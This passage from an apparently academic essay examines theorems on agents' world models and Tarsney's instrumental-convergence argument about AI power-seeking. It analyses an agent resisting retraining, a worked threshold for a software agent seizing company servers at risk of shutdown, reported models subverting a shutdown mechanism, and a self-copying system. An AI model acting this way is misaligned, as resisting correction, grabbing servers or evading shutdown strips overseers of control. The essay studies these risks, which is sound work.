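The theorem also has a richness assumption, about goals rather than acts or states. Few people would ask an agent to make "up" fail at least 30 times in 100, and competence at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee competence at this one. To recover the whole model, the observer needs goals of this kind for every cell and every move. The environment must also be finite, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so nothing it does can be irreversible.

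*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces some of these demands. It uses a much smaller family of goals and extends the result to agents that randomize or can't see the full state. For agents that randomize, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move could achieve half the best possible success rate on all the either-or goals, and those moves would reveal nothing. A related result in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) requires the agent to be optimal on a "sufficiently rich class of goals". Letcher, Fellows and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that learn to estimate the value of actions, if training covers a sufficiently rich set of reward functions.

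The grid system can't satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems, because it takes no goal as input. A language-model agent accepts any goal someone can describe, so the approach suits it better. But the theorems are about what such an agent knows, and its goals come from the person instructing it. An agent that could achieve any goal equally well would have a very accurate world model, but its success wouldn't be evidence that it has a goal of its own.

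Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which can be used to attribute beliefs to an agent that has learned nothing about its environment. They also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own beliefs, true or false, if the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. This variant doesn't require a ranking of all acts, but it still assumes that the agent has a world model and uses it consistently across the same wide range of goals.

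### What the arguments about power require

Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain things, such as power or survival, are useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers a general version of the argument. Tarsney assumes outright that the agent maximizes expected utility, and in a footnote expresses doubt about the usual defense of this assumption, that training eliminates agents open to sure losses.

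Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about. In this model, the agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives complete indifference zero probability. The agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some more. It is certain to choose the first if that larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.

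A real choice usually gives the agent some options and removes others, and then the result can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent exclude an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each position.

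| | Agent for which one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | Agent for which one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favor one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first position, while one that is hard to please chooses the second. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will do without some information about their goals.

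Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is an exception. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would want it, unless the agent already has very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney thinks the argument is much less predictive if AI agents live in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky.

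These results depend on a coarse description of outcomes. If an outcome includes the agent's whole history, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome. Neither set of lotteries can then contain the other, so the two results about larger sets don't apply. Tarsney has a weaker result that ignores which outcomes an agent can bring about, but it only shows that a random agent is *at least as likely* to choose the larger set.

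Some parts of the argument don't need expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and can choose between a position that lets it bring about either and one that only allows B. It has a reason to choose the first position, as long as doing so has no drawbacks and it expects to choose A later. This requires only one stable preference, even if the agent has preferential gaps everywhere else.

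The same is true of an agent's resistance to changes in its goals. An agent that prefers more paperclips to fewer, and expects that it would make fewer after retraining, has a reason to prevent the retraining, even if it can't compare paperclips with anything else. But its preference has to concern what happens after the retraining, and it has to foresee the retraining's effect. An agent that cares only about the quality of its current answer has no such reason, even if its preferences among answers satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

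Predicting whether an agent will take a risk requires more. Suppose the software agent could try to take control of the company's servers, but the company would shut it down if it failed. If control has a utility of 0.9, the agent's present position 0.5 and shutdown 0, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of failure is below 44 percent. If an observer knows only that the present position is worth between 0.5 and 0.8, the threshold could be anywhere from 11 to 44 percent. The observer can then predict that the agent will make the attempt at a 5 percent chance of failure, but can't tell what it will do at 30 percent. So this step needs utilities, though a range may be enough. It also needs something like continuity, because an agent that gave absolute priority to obeying the company wouldn't make the attempt at any odds.

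Claims about *most* possible goals need the strongest assumptions, because they require both expected utility, or something close to it, and an assumption about which utility functions are likely. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems' goals resemble random draws. Developers choose the training, and an agent might acquire an aversion to seeking power as such. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. This seems a fair description of ignorance, but evidence about a particular system's training could make either one more likely.

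The options also have to include the means of gaining power. An ordinary chess program prefers winning to losing in every game and may play far better than any person, but it searches only through moves on the board. Taking memory from other programs is not among its options, however useful that would be.

Bales has a more general doubt about how informative expected utility theory is. Even if an advanced system acts as though it maximizes expected utility, we can predict little about what it will do until we know something about its utilities. The doubt seems justified, but it gives no reason to think that capable systems are safe. The researchers who saw models subvert a shutdown mechanism to finish a task didn't need to derive a utility function for any of them. A system that copied itself to new servers at every opportunity, but chose incoherently in everything else, wouldn't satisfy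 the axioms and could still be very hard to stop.
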